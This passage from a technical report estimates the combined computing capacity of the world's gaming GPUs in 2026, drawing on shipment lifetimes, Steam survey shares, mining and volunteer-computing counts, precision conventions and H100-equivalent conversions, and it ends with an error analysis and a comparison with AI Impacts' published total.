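| RTX 3080 (2020) | 760 | 93 | 10 million | 8 million |

The correct divisor is the average hash rate of all the cards that were mining. An equal mix of the oldest and fastest cards in the table would average 62 million hashes a second, close to the rate of the middle card, so about 13 million cards is a reasonable central estimate.

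The share of specialized machines is harder to determine, because the network recorded hashes, not the equipment that produced them. If that share was 10%, the middle estimate rises to 15 million cards, and if it was 40%, the estimate falls to 10 million. Some of the remaining GPUs were mining-only models without a display output, which do not belong in a count of gaming cards.

Thirteen million cards would be about 14% of those shipped in 2020 and 2021 combined, or less if miners were still using many older cards. Dow estimated that miners bought more than three million cards in 2017, about 7% of the roughly 46 million shipped that year. The two results are compatible, since the 2021 mining boom was larger and miners could accumulate cards over several years. The hash rate therefore provides no evidence that miners bought most of the cards, although shortages at the time may have given that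 impression.

Ethereum then switched to a system that chooses who adds each block based on how much currency they have deposited, which made the cards useless for mining it. Some owners moved to smaller currencies, but those networks paid too little to keep all the cards in use. Others sold their cards second-hand or stored them. The used cards may have deepened that year's slump in shipments of new cards.

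Nobody recorded how many mining cards went to gamers, but the number has little effect on the 2026 estimate. If all 13 million mining cards came from the 2020 and 2021 cohorts, the estimate includes roughly 7 million of them, because about 57% of those cohorts are still in use in the six-year case. If owners had instead scrapped every mining card in 2022, the number of boards in use would be only 3% lower.

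### Volunteer computing networks

Volunteer projects can identify the GPU in each computer that connects to them, but they reach far fewer owners. Folding@home reached its peak speed of 2.43 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic attracted many new volunteers. If GPUs did all the work and averaged 5 to 10 teraFLOP/s each, the project was using between 240,000 and 490,000 GPUs. CPUs did some of the work, which would lower this estimate, but it would be higher if the GPUs averaged less than 5 teraFLOP/s. Half a million GPUs would be 0.2% of the 241 million boards in the six-year case.

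More detailed records are available for BOINC, the software that many other volunteer projects use. *Correlated Resource Models of Internet End Hosts* (Heien, Kondo and Anderson, 2010) covers computers that ran BOINC for SETI@home, a search for radio signals from other civilizations. Between 300,000 and 350,000 of these computers were active at a time. In September 2009, when BOINC began recording GPUs, 12.7% of active computers reported one, or roughly 40,000 GPUs. A year later 23.8% did, or between 70,000 and 85,000 GPUs.

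Most of those owners probably did not buy a GPU that year. The share of active computers reporting an AMD Radeon card rose from 1.5% to 7.5%, while the share with a GeForce rose only from 10.5% to 15.1%. A fivefold increase for one brand within a year suggests that BOINC had started recognizing cards it previously missed, much as the Steam survey did with the RX 9070 XT.

The SETI@home study also includes a survival curve, but it measures how long volunteers took part, so it is a poor guide to how long gaming cards stay in use. Heien and colleagues found that the time between a computer's first and last connection fits a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.58 and a scale of 135, apparently in days. The mean is about seven months and the median about 10 weeks. A shape below 1 means that the risk of leaving falls with time, whereas hardware that wears out becomes more likely to fail as it ages.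 The risk of leaving would fall if many people tried the program briefly and a few stayed for years.

Because of the same turnover, only about an eighth of the 2.7 million computers in the full five-year record were active at any one time. By 2019, BOINC's volunteers had about 560,000 GPUs, well under 1% of the boards in use. Volunteers also probably own better hardware than most people. Their records can show how fast particular cards run on real work, but using them to estimate the worldwide total would require knowing what fraction of owners volunteer, and that fraction can't be estimated without the total.

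### Comparing the counts

| Method | What it counts | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments, 4-year mean lifetime | Desktop and laptop GPUs in use | September 2026 | 240 to 260 million |
| Shipments, 6-year mean lifetime | Same | September 2026 | 360 to 390 million |
| Shipments, 8-year mean lifetime | Same | September 2026 | 490 to 520 million |
| Steam users, with additions | Discrete GPUs used for games in a month | 2026 | 130 to 300 million |
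| Nvidia's statements | RTX GPUs in use | January 2024 | Over 100 million |
| Ethereum's hash rate | GPUs mining one currency | September 2022 | 10 to 15 million |
| Folding@home's peak speed | GPUs lent to one project | 2020 | 240,000 to 490,000 |
| BOINC records | GPUs lent to many projects | 2019 | 560,000 |

The mining and volunteer figures are minimums that are far too low to distinguish between the three lifetimes. Nvidia's figure is a much higher minimum, but it is almost three years old and leaves out AMD, Intel and GTX cards. Only the Steam count is broad enough to test the shipment estimates.

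The middle Steam estimate of about 200 million is roughly 175 million below the six-year case. Unsold stock accounts for only about 4 million of the gap. Workstation boards and cheap cards in office computers account for more, since their owners may never use an online game store. Many other cards may be in family computers or older second machines rarely used for games. The Steam estimate could also be too low, particularly if d is above 1.1.

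A shorter lifetime would by itself explain much of the gap. At about 62 million desktop and laptop GPUs a year, 200 million in use corresponds to a mean lifetime of 3.2 years, and the high estimate of about 300 million corresponds to 4.8 years. Lifetime here means how long people regularly play games on a card, which is shorter than the time the card spends in a working computer.

An eight-year lifetime is the hardest to reconcile with the Steam count, because even with the high estimate, about 40% of all gaming GPUs would have to be in working computers that nobody used for games that month. With a six-year lifetime, the share is about 20%, which is plausible given the number of boards in offices and workstations. A four-year lifetime fits within the Steam range without any such cards. Six years therefore remains a usable assumption for cards in working computers, though the true mean is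 more likely below six than above. Four years is the better assumption for cards that people regularly play games on.

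## Choosing a measure of computing power per card

The remaining factor in the master formula is F(m), the speed of one card. For Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top-end gaming card released in 2025, published speeds range from 105 trillion to 3,352 trillion operations a second. Choosing the wrong one can cause a 32-fold error, far larger than any error from the assumed lifetime.

### Cores, clock speed and 32-bit arithmetic

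Games mostly use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which a GPU processes on its general-purpose cores. In each clock cycle, a core can multiply two numbers and add a third to the result. That counts as two operations, so

peak FLOP/s = 2 × cores × clock speed

Nvidia lists 3,584 cores for the RTX 3060 and a boost clock of 1.78 GHz, or 1.78 billion cycles a second. The peak is therefore 2 × 3,584 × 1.78 billion, or about 12.8 teraFLOP/s. The hardware database page *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 GA104 Specs* lists 12.74 because it uses the more exact clock of 1.777 GHz. The boost clock is the speed a card reaches when power and temperature allow. At the guaranteed base clock of 1.32 GHz, the card would reach only 9.5 teraFLOP/s, but makers nearly always quote the boost figure.

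The formula is also a quick way to check published numbers. In its paper on Blackwell, the chip design behind the RTX 50 series, Nvidia lists the RTX 3080 at 34.1 teraFLOP/s. But the formula gives 29.8 for the card's 8,704 cores at 1.71 GHz. The higher figure matches the one for the RTX 3080 Ti in Nvidia's earlier paper on the RTX 40 series, so someone probably copied it from the wrong card.

Some model names cover more than one card. The 8 GB RTX 3050 has 2,560 cores and a peak of 9.1 teraFLOP/s, while the 6 GB version has 2,304 slower cores and a peak of 6.8 teraFLOP/s. An estimator who can't tell the versions apart could be off by up to a third for that model.

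AMD's recent cards need a different multiplier. For the RX 9070 XT, which has 4,096 cores and a boost clock of 2.97 GHz, the formula gives 24.3 teraFLOP/s, but AMD's *Radeon RX 9070 XT* lists 48.7. AMD counts four operations per cycle because each core can start two multiply-and-add instructions at once. A program's instructions cannot always be paired this way, so the full figure is harder to reach than Nvidia's.

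### What tensor cores add

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Nvidia explains that a tensor core does this for a small block of a matrix in a single instruction, instead of one element at a time. The tensor cores of an RTX 5070 reach 61.7 teraFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and up to 247 on 8-bit numbers, compared with 30.9 for its general-purpose cores. Programs that do not multiply matrices get no benefit from tensor cores.

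Nvidia first put tensor cores in gaming cards with the RTX 20 series in 2018, so the GTX 10 series and earlier cards have none. The cheaper GTX 16 series came out later but also lacks them. Smith and Oh (2019) point out in *The NVIDIA GeForce GTX 1660 Ti Review, Feat. EVGA XC GAMING* that tensor cores and ray-tracing hardware take up a lot of space on a chip, and larger chips cost more to make. The TU116 and TU117 chips in most GTX 16 cards have neither, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Goes Nuts and Readies Two More GeForce GTX 1650 Variants*.

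Instead of tensor cores, Nvidia gave the GTX 1660 Ti separate 16-bit cores that run at twice the speed of the 32-bit ones, according to TechPowerUp's *EVGA GeForce GTX 1660 Ti XC Black 6 GB Review*. Nvidia's *GeForce GTX 1660 Ti’s Advanced Shaders Accelerate Performance In The Latest Games* puts the card at 5.5 teraFLOP/s for 32-bit numbers and 11 for 16-bit. The older GTX 1060 runs at 4.4 teraFLOP/s for both. Old GTX cards therefore add a little to a 32-bit total and almost nothing to a total based on tensor speeds.

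### How headline figures grow

Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* advertises "3352 AI TOPS" (trillions of operations per second). The Blackwell paper gives the steps that connect that number to the card's 32-bit speed.

| Numbers multiplied | Running total kept in | Skipped zeros counted | Trillion operations/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, general-purpose cores | 32 bits | No | 104.8 |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 32 bits | No | 209.5 |
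| 16-bit, tensor cores | 16 bits | No | 419 |
| 8-bit, tensor cores | 16 bits | No | 838 |
| 4-bit, tensor cores | 32 bits | No | 1,676 |
| 4-bit, tensor cores | 32 bits | Yes | 3,352 |

Lower precision is the easiest of these changes to recognize. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed but makes the numbers less precise. Many trained AI models still work well with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, but physics simulations usually do not.

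The last row depends on sparsity. Some of the values in a neural network can be set to zero with little loss of accuracy. If a developer does this to two of every four values, the tensor cores can skip multiplying by the zeros and finish in as little as half the time. Makers count the skipped operations as though the chip had done them. Nvidia has supported sparsity since the RTX 30 series, and AMD has supported it on gaming cards since the RX 9000 series, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD RDNA 4 and Radeon RX 9000-series GPUs start at $549*. Most networks do not have the required pattern, so the "dense" figure, which excludes skipped operations, is better for an estimate.

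Headline performance figures for data center chips are inflated too. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 teraFLOP/s for 8-bit numbers and marks the figure with an asterisk. According to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a guide for users of a university cluster, values with an asterisk are half as large without sparsity.

Accumulation precision is harder to spot because most advertisements leave it out. It is the number of bits a tensor core uses for the running total when it adds up the many products that make one entry of a result. A 16-bit total overflows above 65,504 and loses small contributions, so developers normally train models with 32-bit accumulation. GeForce cards multiply 16-bit numbers half as fast with 32-bit accumulation as with 16-bit accumulation, while the H100 runs at the same speed with either.

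Nvidia's 2022 paper gives the RTX 4090 a dense speed of 660.6 teraFLOP/s for 8-bit floating-point numbers with 32-bit accumulation, but its 2025 paper gives 330.3. The lower figure fits the pattern of the other cards. Measuring speed with 8-bit integers avoids the problem, because the tensor cores add up their products in 32 bits at full speed.

### Common cards beside an H100 and a B200

The next table shows dense speeds in teraFLOP/s. The 16-bit column assumes 32-bit accumulation, and the 8-bit column gives each chip's highest speed. The RTX 20 and 30 series do not support 8-bit floating-point numbers, so their 8-bit speeds are in trillions of integer operations per second. The last column divides each chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's.

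| Chip | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | Share of an H100 at 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1650 | 3.0 | 6.0 | none | |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 14.2 | 56.9 | 228 | 0.115 |
| RTX 3060 | 12.7 | 25.5 | 102 | 0.051 |
| RTX 4060 | 15.1 | 30.2 | 121 | 0.061 |
| RTX 4060 (laptop) | 9.0 to 14.6 | 18 to 29 | 72 to 116 | 0.037 to 0.059 |
| RTX 5070 | 30.9 | 61.7 | 247 | 0.125 |
| RX 9070 XT | 48.7 | 195 | 389 | 0.197 |
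| RTX 4090 | 82.6 | 165 | 661 | 0.334 |
| RTX 5090 | 104.8 | 210 | 838 | 0.423 |
| H100 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | 1 |
| B200 | 75 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 2.27 |

Most of these figures come from Nvidia's and AMD's specifications. Nvidia publishes totals for a server with eight B200s, so the B200 row shows one-eighth of each total, with the tensor speeds also halved to remove the gain from sparsity. The GTX 1650 row uses Guru3D's count of 896 cores and a boost clock of 1.665 GHz, and the RTX 4060 row uses the count of 3,072 cores from Custom PC's *Nvidia Ada Lovelace GPU architecture explained* and a boost clock of 2.46 GHz.

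An RTX 5070 has 46% of an H100's speed at 32 bits, 12% at 8 bits and 6% at 16 bits, so the choice of precision can change the ratio more than sevenfold. An RTX 5090 is faster than either data center chip at 32 bits but only about a fifth as fast as an H100 at 16 bits. Nvidia designed the H100 mainly for matrix multiplication, and its tensor cores run 15 times as fast on 16-bit numbers as its general-purpose cores do on 32-bit numbers, compared with twice as fast on recent GeForce cards.

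The choice of column also changes how gaming cards compare. AMD publishes one dense speed per precision, with no reduction for 32-bit accumulation, so the RX 9070 XT is within 7% of the RTX 5090's speed at 16 bits. In the other two columns, it is less than half as fast as the RTX 5090.

An RTX 4090 has a sixth of an H100's speed when both chips are measured at 16-bit precision, and a third at 8-bit precision, which is the ratio in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The ratio falls to a twelfth only when the RTX 4090's 32-bit speed is compared with the H100's 16-bit speed.

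Nvidia's description of the H100 can cause a similar mix-up. It gives a speed of one petaFLOP/s for "single-precision" matrix multiplication. Single precision normally means 32-bit numbers, but this figure is for TF32, a format that rounds them to fewer digits, and it includes the speedup from sparsity. The H100's true 32-bit speed is 67 teraFLOP/s.

The right column depends on the question. The 32-bit speed suits games and many scientific programs, and the 16-bit speed with 32-bit accumulation suits training AI models. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, used peak 16-bit tensor speed to compare the hardware behind 5,360 research papers. They multiplied it by the number of GPUs, as a capacity estimate does, and cautioned that the result measures what the hardware could do, not how much researchers used it.

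### Converting a gaming card to H100-equivalents

Comparisons with the world's AI chips usually require the 8-bit column. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* adds up different chips by converting each to H100-equivalents (H100e), using its peak number of 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI leaves gaming GPUs out of these counts, so an estimator has to convert them separately:

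H100e per card = dense 8-bit speed in teraFLOP/s / 1,979

An RTX 5070 equals 247 / 1,979, or 0.125, H100-equivalents (H100e), so eight of them make one H100e. Amazon's Trainium2, a data center chip, equals about 0.67 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

The 32-bit speed is enough to calculate H100e for most recent cards. The dense 8-bit speed of the RTX 30, 40 and 50 series is eight times the 32-bit speed, so dividing the 32-bit teraFLOP/s by 247 gives H100e. The same divisor works for the RX 9070 XT. For the RTX 20 series, the multiple is sixteen and the divisor is 124, because Nvidia later doubled the number of general-purpose 32-bit cores in each section of the chip without doubling tensor speed. An RTX 2080 Ti from 2018 therefore has nearly the same H100e as an RTX 5070, with less than half the 32-bit speed.

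GTX cards have no tensor speed to convert to H100e. If their 16-bit speed is used instead, a GTX 1650 counts as 0.003 H100e, and leaving such cards out barely changes the total.

The most likely mistake is to divide a card's advertised figure by the H100's dense one. For the RTX 5090, dividing the advertised 3,352 by 1,979 gives 1.7 H100e, four times the correct 0.42. Advertised figures for the RTX 50 series must first be divided by four, because sparsity and the step from 8 to 4 bits each double them. The same applies to the RX 9070 XT's 1,557, which AMD labels as 4-bit with sparsity. The RTX 4090's advertised 1.3 petaFLOP/s is already an 8-bit figure, so it only needs to be halved to undo sparsity.

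The table's dense 8-bit speed for the RX 9070 XT also agrees with the total processing performance (TPP) of 3,114 on AMD's specification page. TPP, a measure used in US export rules, is a chip's dense speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so dividing 3,114 by eight gives the table's figure of 389.

"8-bit" can refer to integers or floating-point numbers, and the difference matters for some newer chips. Nvidia lists eight B300s, the B200's successor, at 72 quadrillion operations a second for 8-bit floating-point numbers but only 3 quadrillion for 8-bit integers. One B300 would count as 2.3 H100e by the first figure and less than a tenth of one by the second. Epoch AI's definition refers to peak speed, so the faster format applies.

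H100e still overstates GeForce cards' performance in training. With 32-bit accumulation, an RTX 5070's 8-bit floating-point speed drops from 247 to 123.5 teraFLOP/s, and its value drops from 0.125 to 0.062 H100e. The H100e values of RTX 40 series cards also halve. The higher conversion is consistent with Epoch AI's counts, but it is based on the cards' maximum 8-bit speed.

The H100-equivalent also becomes a less consistent unit over time as designers favor lower precision. Nvidia's preliminary specifications for a newer data center GPU with 288 GB of memory list dense speeds of 17.5 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits and 4 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits. The chip is therefore equivalent to 8.8 H100s at 8 bits but only four at 16 bits.

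### Laptop power limits

A laptop GPU rarely matches the desktop card of the same name. It sometimes uses a smaller chip, as in the laptop RTX 5090, which has 10,496 cores, fewer than half as many as the desktop version. A laptop GPU's speed also depends on how much power the laptop's maker allows it to draw, which varies with the laptop's size and cooling.

*NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List*, from the same hardware database as the RTX 3060 page, gives the laptop RTX 5090 a peak of 44.4 teraFLOP/s at 95 watts and 57 at 150 watts. The desktop card reaches 104.8 at 575 watts. Raising the laptop card's power limit by 58% increases its peak speed by only 28%, because a chip needs disproportionately more power as its clock speed rises.

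The RTX 4060 laptop chip matters more for an estimate because it is one of the most common GPUs in the Steam survey. It has the same 3,072 cores as the desktop card, but its boost clock ranges from 1.47 to 2.37 GHz depending on the power limit. That limit varies from 35 to 115 watts, and Steam does not report it. Using the middle of the resulting performance range, 11.8 teraFLOP/s, keeps the error for any one laptop below about 25%. Using the desktop card's speed would give a figure 28% higher than that middle value.

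### Peak and sustained speed

A card can run somewhat faster than its rated peak. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* reports an observed clock speed of 2.91 GHz for the RTX 5090, compared with its rated boost of 2.41 GHz. At 2.91 GHz, the 32-bit formula gives 127 teraFLOP/s, 21% above the specification, though the card may not sustain that speed through hours of heavy work. For the RX 9070 XT, AMD also publishes a lower "game frequency" of 2.4 GHz, at which its 32-bit speed would be 39 teraFLOP/s instead of the rated peak of 48.7.

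Real programs fall short of peak speed by much more than they gain from a fast clock. Cores sit idle while they wait for data from memory or from other chips, and few programs consist only of multiplications and additions. Meta trained Llama 3.1 with a carefully tuned program on H100 machines built for such work, but its engineers achieved only 38% to 43% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed, or roughly 400 teraFLOP/s per GPU.

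The volunteer computers that Anderson described delivered 4% of their assumed peak. This figure does not measure the efficiency of a gaming card at full load, because many of the devices probably had a lower peak than Anderson assumed, and the average includes time when the computer was off or its owner was using it.

An estimate of sustained capacity multiplies the peak by a utilization rate:

sustained FLOP/s = peak FLOP/s × utilization

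At 40% utilization, an RTX 5070 would sustain about 25 teraFLOP/s of 16-bit training work. Comparisons between gaming cards and data center chips usually use peak speeds for both, which is fair only if the two achieve similar utilization. A single gaming card working on a small model might match a data center chip's utilization, but thousands of cards in separate homes would have lower utilization on a job that requires them to exchange data constantly.

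### Memory size and bandwidth

Two chips with equal FLOP/s can differ widely in what they can run. Memory size limits how large a model the chip can hold, and bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory, often limits how fast the model runs. The table's memory figures for the B200 are Nvidia's figures for a server with eight B200s, divided by eight.

| Chip | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | 8-bit speed, compared with H100 | Bandwidth, compared with H100 |
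|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | 12 | 672 | 12% | 20% |
| RX 9070 XT | 16 | 640 | 20% | 19% |
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 1,792 | 42% | 53% |
| H100 | 80 | 3,350 | 100% | 100% |
| B200 | 180 | 8,000 | 227% | 239% |

Suppose an RTX 5070 runs a language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), stored at 8 bits each. The model takes up 8 GB, and the card has to read all of it to produce each token, or piece of a word. It can read the model at most 84 times a second, which limits it to 84 tokens a second. At two operations per parameter for each token, that is 1.3 teraFLOP/s, about half a percent of the card's 8-bit peak. An H100 could produce up to 419 tokens a second, so the RTX 5070's limit is a fifth of the H100's, a higher ratio than that between their 8-bit peaks.

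That advantage shrinks when a server answers many users at once, because it can read the model once for all of them and arithmetic becomes the limit. The advantage disappears for large models. A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters fits on one H100 but would take up almost all the memory of six RTX 5070s. The six cards would have to pass results over PCIe at up to 128 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the links between H100s.

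In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity of data center chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. No such index exists for gaming cards, but their small memory and slow links would probably lower their share of the total for large models.

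### Using dollars instead of cards

Estimating capacity from total spending requires only the FLOP/s that a dollar buys, not specifications for individual models. AI Impacts based that figure on a 2022 study by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu that fitted trend lines to a dataset of GPUs. AI Impacts used the trend for all GPUs in the dataset for its central estimate, the trend for machine learning GPUs for its low estimate, and the trend for GPUs with the most FLOP/s per dollar for its high estimate. All three used 32-bit speed. AI Impacts later added a warning that its figures probably reflect peak performance.

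The shortcut works when buyers keep choosing a similar mix of products, but gaming cards and data center chips offer very different speeds for the same money. Epoch AI derives an average price of about $25,000 per H100-generation chip from Nvidia's statement that 4 million chips brought in $100 billion. The RTX 3060 launched at $329. The table shows the combined speed that $1 billion would buy at those prices.

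| | 40,000 H100s (exaFLOP/s) | 3.04 million RTX 3060s (exaFLOP/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 2.7 | 38.7 | 14 |
| Dense 16-bit | 39.6 | 77.4 | 2 |
| Dense 8-bit | 79.2 | 310 | 4 |

If spending moves from gaming cards to data center chips, a method that keeps using the old 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar overestimates the computing power bought with the new spending by a factor of up to 14. The example understates the gap because Nvidia receives only part of a gaming card's retail price, so a billion dollars of its revenue represents more than 3 million cards.

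Price swings cause errors within the gaming market as well. Revenue from add-in boards fell by 53% from 2021 to 2022, but the number of boards fell by only 23%. Much of the difference came from the end of the mining boom, during which buyers had paid far above list price. Applying list-price FLOP/s per dollar to 2021 revenue would therefore overstate the computing capacity sold that year by the equivalent of millions of cards.

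The method also makes it easy to add together speeds measured at different precisions. AI Impacts added the 32-bit speed of GPUs to the 16-bit speed of Google's TPUs because the 16-bit format covers the same range of values, but range does not affect how fast a chip runs. The mismatch hardly affected the 2023 total, because TPUs made up less than 1% of it. It could matter more now, since Epoch AI reports that Google's chip supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

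## A worked estimate for 2026, and how published totals compare

At the end of September 2026, the world's gaming GPUs had a combined peak of about 5.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s at 32 bits. This total is an original calculation from public data, and no one else has checked it. Anyone who prefers a different lifetime or laptop ratio can change that number and recalculate the total.

### The count and the mix of models

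If desktop boards last six years on average, 241 million are in use. Adding 55% for laptops, the middle of the range that shipments suggest, gives another 133 million GPUs and a total of 374 million.

The next step requires every model's share. Internet café computers distorted the sample behind Valve's full table for September 2026, but the table also lists each model's change since August. Subtracting those changes gives the shares for August, when Simplified Chinese was at its usual 24%. The RTX 5070's share, for example, was 5.86% in September and 3.56% in August.

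In August, 77.8% of surveyed computers had named discrete GPUs. Nvidia made 88% of these GPUs, consistent with the nearly 90% reported for July in TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5070 is now the third most popular desktop gaming GPU*. The next table groups the models by generation. Speeds are calculated from each model's core count and boost clock, with laptop chips assigned the middle of their range.

| Group | Share of surveyed computers | 32-bit (teraFLOP/s) | Dense 16-bit | Dense 8-bit |
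|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GTX and GT | 10.6% | 4.3 | 6.5 | none |
| RTX 20 | 4.0% | 8.0 | 32 | 128 |
| RTX 30 | 13.9% | 16.9 | 34 | 135 |
| RTX 40 | 12.3% | 31.5 | 63 | 252 |
| RTX 50 | 12.9% | 33.8 | 68 | 271 |
| AMD RX 6000 and older | 4.9% | 9.4 | 17 | none |
| AMD RX 7000 | 2.0% | 41.0 | 82 | 82 |
| AMD RX 9000 | 2.3% | 40.2 | 161 | 321 |
| **All of the above** | **63.0%** | **21.6** | **46.6** | **157** |
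| RTX laptop chips | 14.8% | 12.1 | 24.2 | 97 |

Desktop cards from the RTX 40 and 50 series make up a third of the discrete GPUs in the survey but supply 54% of the total 32-bit speed. The RTX 4090 and 5090 supply 6.5% of the speed, although together they are only one in 70 of the GPUs. GTX and GT cards are 14% of the GPUs and supply 3% of the speed. An error in the number of old cards therefore changes the total much less than an error in the number of new ones.

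The choice of month matters little. Without the correction, the September table gives an average desktop speed of 22.5 teraFLOP/s, only 4% higher, because the café computers mostly had mid-range cards.

The 55% ratio of laptop GPUs to desktop cards may be too high, because the survey shows only 38 laptop GPUs for every 100 desktop cards among Nvidia chips from the RTX 30 series onward. (Older laptop chips often share a row with the desktop card of the same name, so they can't be counted separately.) But Steam may miss some laptops by reporting their integrated GPU, and Nvidia's statements about its customers pointed to a ratio above 55%. The estimate therefore stays at 55%, with a possible range of 40% to 70%.

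### A correction for cards that Steam misses

In a given month, people play games on only about 200 million of the 374 million GPUs, so the survey provides little information about the rest, which are probably slower on average.

If the survey misses 40% of all the cards in use, and those cards run at 60% of the average surveyed speed, the true average is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 84% of the surveyed average. The estimate uses a factor of 0.85, which also allows for the "Other" row and for the older laptop chips missing from the last line of the table. This factor is the least certain number in the calculation, and no published data would settle it.

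### The total at three precisions

At 32 bits, the desktop cards contribute 241 million × 21.6 teraFLOP/s × 0.85, or about 4,420 exaFLOP/s. The laptops add 133 million × 12.1 × 0.85, or 1,370. The same steps at the other precisions give these totals in exaFLOP/s:

| Precision | Desktop | Laptop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 4,420 | 1,370 | 5,790 |
| Dense 16-bit | 9,550 | 2,740 | 12,290 |
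| Dense 8-bit | 32,200 | 10,900 | 43,100 |

Dividing the last total by an H100's 1,979 teraFLOP/s gives about 22 million H100e. The world's gaming GPUs average 15.5 teraFLOP/s each at 32-bit precision, and together they have about the same capacity as 374 million RTX 4060s.

With the errors discussed below, the ranges are:

| Measure | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 4.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s | 5.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s | 7.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s |
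| Dense 16-bit | 9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s | 12 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s | 17 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s |
| H100e | 16 million | 22 million | 30 million |

Counting only the roughly 200 million GPUs that people play games on in a month gives a lower total. At the survey's average of 19.8 teraFLOP/s each, these GPUs provide 4.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s at 32 bits. This estimate needs no correction for other cards.

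### Checks against older survey tables

The count of boards can also be checked against the survey. RTX 50 and RX 9000 cards were 24% of the desktop cards in the August table. Makers shipped about 67 million boards from April 2025, when these generations were becoming common, to August 2026. If 80% of those boards were the new models, and shops still held 4 million of them, about 50 million were in use. If those were 24% of all boards in use, the total was about 205 million. If 95% of shipments were new models, the total was about 245 million. The six-year case, with 241 million, is near the top of this range. Cards outside Steam are probably older, which would make the true number higher.

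Old cards allow a direct test of the lifetime. The GTX 1060's share fell from 1.80% in Valve's table for November 2025 to 1.44% in August 2026, so about 80% of those cards remained in use on Steam after nine months, assuming the total number of cards did not change. About 85% of GTX 1650s remained. If the average GTX 1060 shipped in late 2017 and the average GTX 1650 in late 2020, a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 2 fits these declines with mean lifetimes of 6.7 and 6.2 years, respectively.

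A normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 years fits badly, because it would need a mean of more than nine years to match the slow decline of the GTX 1060 but less than seven years to match that of the GTX 1650. The wider Weibull curve is evidently closer to how gamers retire their cards. Two card models are a small sample, and the shipping dates are guesses, but the result offsets some of the evidence for a lifetime below six years.

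The same two tables show how fast the average card is improving. In November 2025, the average desktop card ran at about 19.2 teraFLOP/s, or 19.6 with an allowance for the RX 9070 XT, which did not yet have its own row. The rise to 21.6 is roughly 15% a year, somewhat below the 20% assumed earlier for new boards.

### How the errors combine

When an estimate multiplies several uncertain numbers, their percentage errors do not simply add up. It is unlikely that every assumption is too high at once, and an overestimate in one partly cancels an underestimate in another. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If the errors are independent, their squares then add:

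ln f = √((ln f<sub>1</sub>)² + (ln f<sub>2</sub>)² + …)

Here f<sub>1</sub> is the factor by which the first assumption could move the total up or down, and f is the combined factor. Two assumptions that could each be off by a factor of 1.2 give a combined factor of 1.29, compared with 1.44 if both errors went the same way.

The table varies one assumption at a time. The ranges are judgments, and each should be wide enough to contain the true value in most cases.

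| Assumption | Range | 32-bit total (10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s) | Factor | Share of squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lifetime | 4 to 8 years | 4.5 to 6.8 | 1.23 | 45% |
| Correction for cards Steam misses | 0.70 to 1.00 | 4.8 to 6.8 | 1.20 | 33% |
| Number of boards shipped | 10% either way | 5.3 to 6.4 | 1.10 | 9% |
| Speed of each model | 10% either way | 5.3 to 6.4 | 1.10 | 9% |
| Laptops per desktop board | 40% to 70% | 5.4 to 6.2 | 1.07 | 4% |
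| **All five combined** | | **4.2 to 7.9** | **1.37** | **100%** |

Card lifetime contributes the most uncertainty, followed closely by the correction for cards outside Steam. Knowing the other three inputs exactly would narrow the combined uncertainty factor only from 1.37 to 1.32, whereas knowing lifetime exactly would narrow it to 1.26. Buying Jon Peddie Research's paid reports would therefore do little to improve an estimate of total capacity, unless they also contained evidence about when cards are retired.

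The lifetime row uses the earlier calculation by year of shipment, in which capacity rises by 52% when the lifetime increases from four to eight years. Multiplying the number of boards by the Steam survey's average speed would double the total instead. But the survey's average would be lower if the old boards in the eight-year case were common on Steam, so most of those boards must be outside the survey.

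The first two errors may not be fully independent, because both depend on how many old cards sit in rarely used computers. If they always went in the same direction, the combined factor would be 1.5 and the range would be 3.8 to 8.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. If all five did, the range would be 3.0 to 11 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

The "speed of each model" row covers factors such as laptop power limits, actual clock speeds, and AMD's practice of counting four operations per cycle for the RX 7000 and RX 9000 series. Counting two, as for other cards, lowers the total by 5%.

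The table omits precision because it is a choice, not an error, but it matters more than everything in the table. The 8-bit total is more than seven times the 32-bit one. Using makers' advertised speeds would inflate the total further. Counting sparsity on every Nvidia card since the RTX 30 series, and 4-bit numbers with sparsity on the RTX 50 and RX 9000 series, would give 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a second for the same 374 million GPUs, 20 times the 32-bit total.

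### AI Impacts' total for 2023

The best documented published total, from AI Impacts, is 3.98 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s for the world's GPUs and TPUs in early 2023, with a range of 1.41 to 7.77 × 10<sup>21</sup>. It covers chips of every kind, including those in data centers.

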